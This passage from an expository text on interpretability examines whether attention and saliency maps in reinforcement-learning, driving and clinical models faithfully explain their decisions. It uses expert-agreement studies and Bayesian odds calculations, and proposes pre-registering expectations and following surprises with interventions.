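Their third claim, which closely resembles the one about highway driving, was that the agent seemed to have learned to watch for nearby enemies, because enemies near the player looked more salient. Across 1,000 frames, the maps made by masking objects showed no consistent link between distance and saliency. In the blur-based maps, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were closer to the player, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. These correlations are about as strong as the link between collision risk and attention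 in the driving policies of Benabdelouahad and colleagues.

Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer or further away. The correlations were now close to zero with object masking, and with blurring they ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 with no consistent direction. Distance was apparently not what made nearby enemies more salient in ordinary play. Wan and colleagues never moved a vehicle, so distance may not explain their plots either. The Amidar results don't show that the agent ignored distance, because saliency may be a poor measure of what it used.

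### Judgements by other specialists

Asking specialists who didn't build the model to judge its attention maps removes one source of bias. The closest example to a policy is a rehabilitation nursing model that estimates the risk of patients with rare diseases and recommends interventions. Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026), in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, trained it on past patient records, without reinforcement learning. Twelve rehabilitation specialists rated 100 of its attention maps from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.01 for consistency with domain knowledge, 3.82 for clinical relevance, 3.54 for usefulness in deciding what to do, and 2.31 for the potential to mislead.

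The specialists noticed that the maps sometimes emphasised features for no clear clinical reason. Nobody tested whether the model's output depended on the highlighted features, so the specialists couldn't know whether it did. Zhao, Hu and Fang warn that the weights aren't definitive explanations, yet they also write that the weights offer a "transparent rationale" for the model's predictions, a description the ratings don't support.

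People who see an attention map before judging it can usually think of a reason why it makes sense. *Morphology-based cytogenetic risk prediction in multiple myeloma from bone marrow smears* uses a better procedure to check a model that predicts genetic changes from images of cells. Two pathologists marked the cells that, in their experience, pointed towards or away from a particular genetic change. Nobody asked them to guess what the model would do. The researchers then compared the marked cells with the fifth of the cells that received the most attention. On average over 50 cases, 68% of the cells in at least one set were in both. Random choices would give about 11% if the pathologists had also marked a fifth of the cells.

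The overlap is good evidence that the layer picks out cells that specialists find informative, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on those cells. The procedure works only if the specialists mark the cells before they see the attention map.

Agreement with experts can become a target in model development. *Rehab-DRLX*, a 2026 deep reinforcement learning model of recovery from neurological injury, includes among its evaluation metrics an "attention alignment score", which measures how well the weights match clinically relevant features. A team that chose between models by such a score would favor weights that look right to experts, even if the model relies on other inputs. Pruthi and colleagues showed that training can change where the weights fall while the model continues to use the same inputs.

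### How much a match is worth

Suppose that faithful weights agree with experts 90% of the time and unfaithful weights agree 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. By Bayes' rule,

odds of faithfulness after a match = odds before × 0.90 / 0.60 = odds before × 1.5

An analyst who started with even odds would have odds of 3 to 2 after a match, or a probability of 60%. A mismatch would change the odds much more, multiplying them by 0.10 / 0.40, or a quarter, and lowering the probability from 50% to 20%. Authors who report the matches and explain away the mismatches therefore discard their most informative results.

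Unfaithful weights can agree with domain knowledge this often because analysts would accept several different results as sensible. Suppose a driving policy has five feature groups, and an analyst would find it sensible for nearby vehicles, road geometry or traffic lights to rank first. A random ranking would then look sensible 60% of the time. If the analyst names only nearby vehicles beforehand, a random ranking would match 20% of the time. Faithful weights would also pass this stricter test less often, perhaps 70% of the time. A match would then multiply the odds that the weights are faithful by 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5, so a prior probability of 50% would rise to 78%.

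Trained weights aren't random, so the real factor is probably lower. For example, nearby vehicles may get weight only because the critic needs them. Repeated matches also add less evidence than they seem to. Five independent matches, each with a factor of 1.5, would multiply the odds by 7.6. But a layer that always gives vehicles the most weight will match the experts in every scene where vehicles matter, so matches in five such scenes may be little more evidence than a match in one.

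The 90% figure also assumes that the policy relies on the inputs an expert would use. Suppose a quarter of high-scoring policies use a shortcut instead, and that faithful weights match expert judgment for only 10% of these policies and 90% of the rest. Faithful weights then match 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of the time, and a match multiplies the odds that the weights are faithful by only 0.70 / 0.60 ≈ 1.17. A match is therefore least informative when shortcuts are common, which is also when an explanation is most needed.

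### Shortcuts and discoveries

If a policy uses a shortcut, a faithful explanation of it should look wrong to an expert, which can help reveal the shortcut. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the planted "hint pixels" described earlier. After seeing the saliency maps, 67.7% said this agent mainly used the hint pixels, and students generally changed their minds about which agent had the more robust strategy.

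Other shortcuts look reasonable. In *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict events in intensive care, such as sepsis or treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin on the following day. The networks appeared to attend to variables that were proxies for clinicians' decisions. For example, a doctor might agree that an order for an infection test is relevant to sepsis. But doctors order the test when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on the order would be little help before then.

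Experts can also miss something. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, November 2026) surveys policies that construct candidate theories of particle physics one step at a time. In string theory, learned strategies revealed previously unknown correlations between possible universes and suggested a rule about families of matter particles that researchers later proved. Someone who treated every departure from expert opinion as a fault would have missed both. The survey attributes these findings to the learned strategies, not to attention weights.

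Some policies represent a theory as a graph of particles and the interactions between them. Anzalone says that attention over the graph's links would be a "natural first layer of attribution" and could show which interactions recur in the theories that a policy finds. But Anzalone adds that attention weights aren't reliable explanations on their own, for the reasons Jain and Wallace gave, and that nobody has yet reported such an analysis for the policies that build such theories.

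A researcher can easily change a particle's charge and calculate whether the theory is still consistent, but that calculation explains only the physics. To explain the policy, the researcher would have to change the unfinished theory and see whether the policy chooses a different next step.

### Writing the expectations down first

An analyst can make the comparison with experts more informative by fixing the expectations in advance. For the driving policy with five feature groups, the procedure could be:

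1. Ask at least two specialists who haven't seen the weights to write down, separately, which group should rank first in several kinds of situation. Decide beforehand whether to use attention shares or weights per token.
2. Have them also name groups that should hardly matter. Planted distractors are useful here.
3. Choose situations in which the ranking should change.
4. Count how often the weights meet the expectations. Do the same for an untrained network, and for the trained policy's weights from randomly chosen other moments.
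5. Follow every surprise with an intervention, and test a random sample of the matches in the same way.

The specialists' list might look like this:

| Situation | Should rank first | Should hardly matter |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | Nearby vehicles | Route |
| Red light, no traffic | Traffic lights | Nearby vehicles |
| Turning off at a green light, no traffic | Route | Nearby vehicles |
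| Sharp bend on an empty road | Road geometry | Traffic lights |

A layer whose ranking never changes can get only one of these four favourites right. A layer that ranked the groups at random each time would get all four right about once in 625 attempts. If the specialists themselves name the same favourite in only 70% of situations, a 70% match between the weights and one specialist may be the best result to expect.

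The controls in the fourth step remove some of the guesswork from the odds calculation. If an untrained network meets 40% of the expectations, a trained policy that meets 50% is only weak evidence that its attention weights are faithful. Unfaithful weights in a trained policy may meet even more than 40%.

Some attention patterns that match domain knowledge also need testing, because a false interpretation can look right. For example, the idea that nearby enemies are more salient in Amidar agreed with common sense, so an analyst who investigated only surprising patterns would have accepted it.

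Suppose the route unexpectedly receives the most attention when another car cuts in. The analyst replaces the route with another valid one and keeps everything else the same. If the policy brakes just as before, and a second realistic replacement also makes no difference, the attention weights were misleading about that moment.

If the braking does change, the policy depends on the route, and the analyst has to find out why. Perhaps cars usually cut in near certain exits during training, so the route predicts cut-ins. The analyst can test this by running the policy in scenes where cars cut in elsewhere. If it brakes too late there, it has learned a shortcut. If it still drives well, the specialists may have overlooked a valid reason to use the route, such as that it shows whether the car will turn off before reaching the other vehicle.
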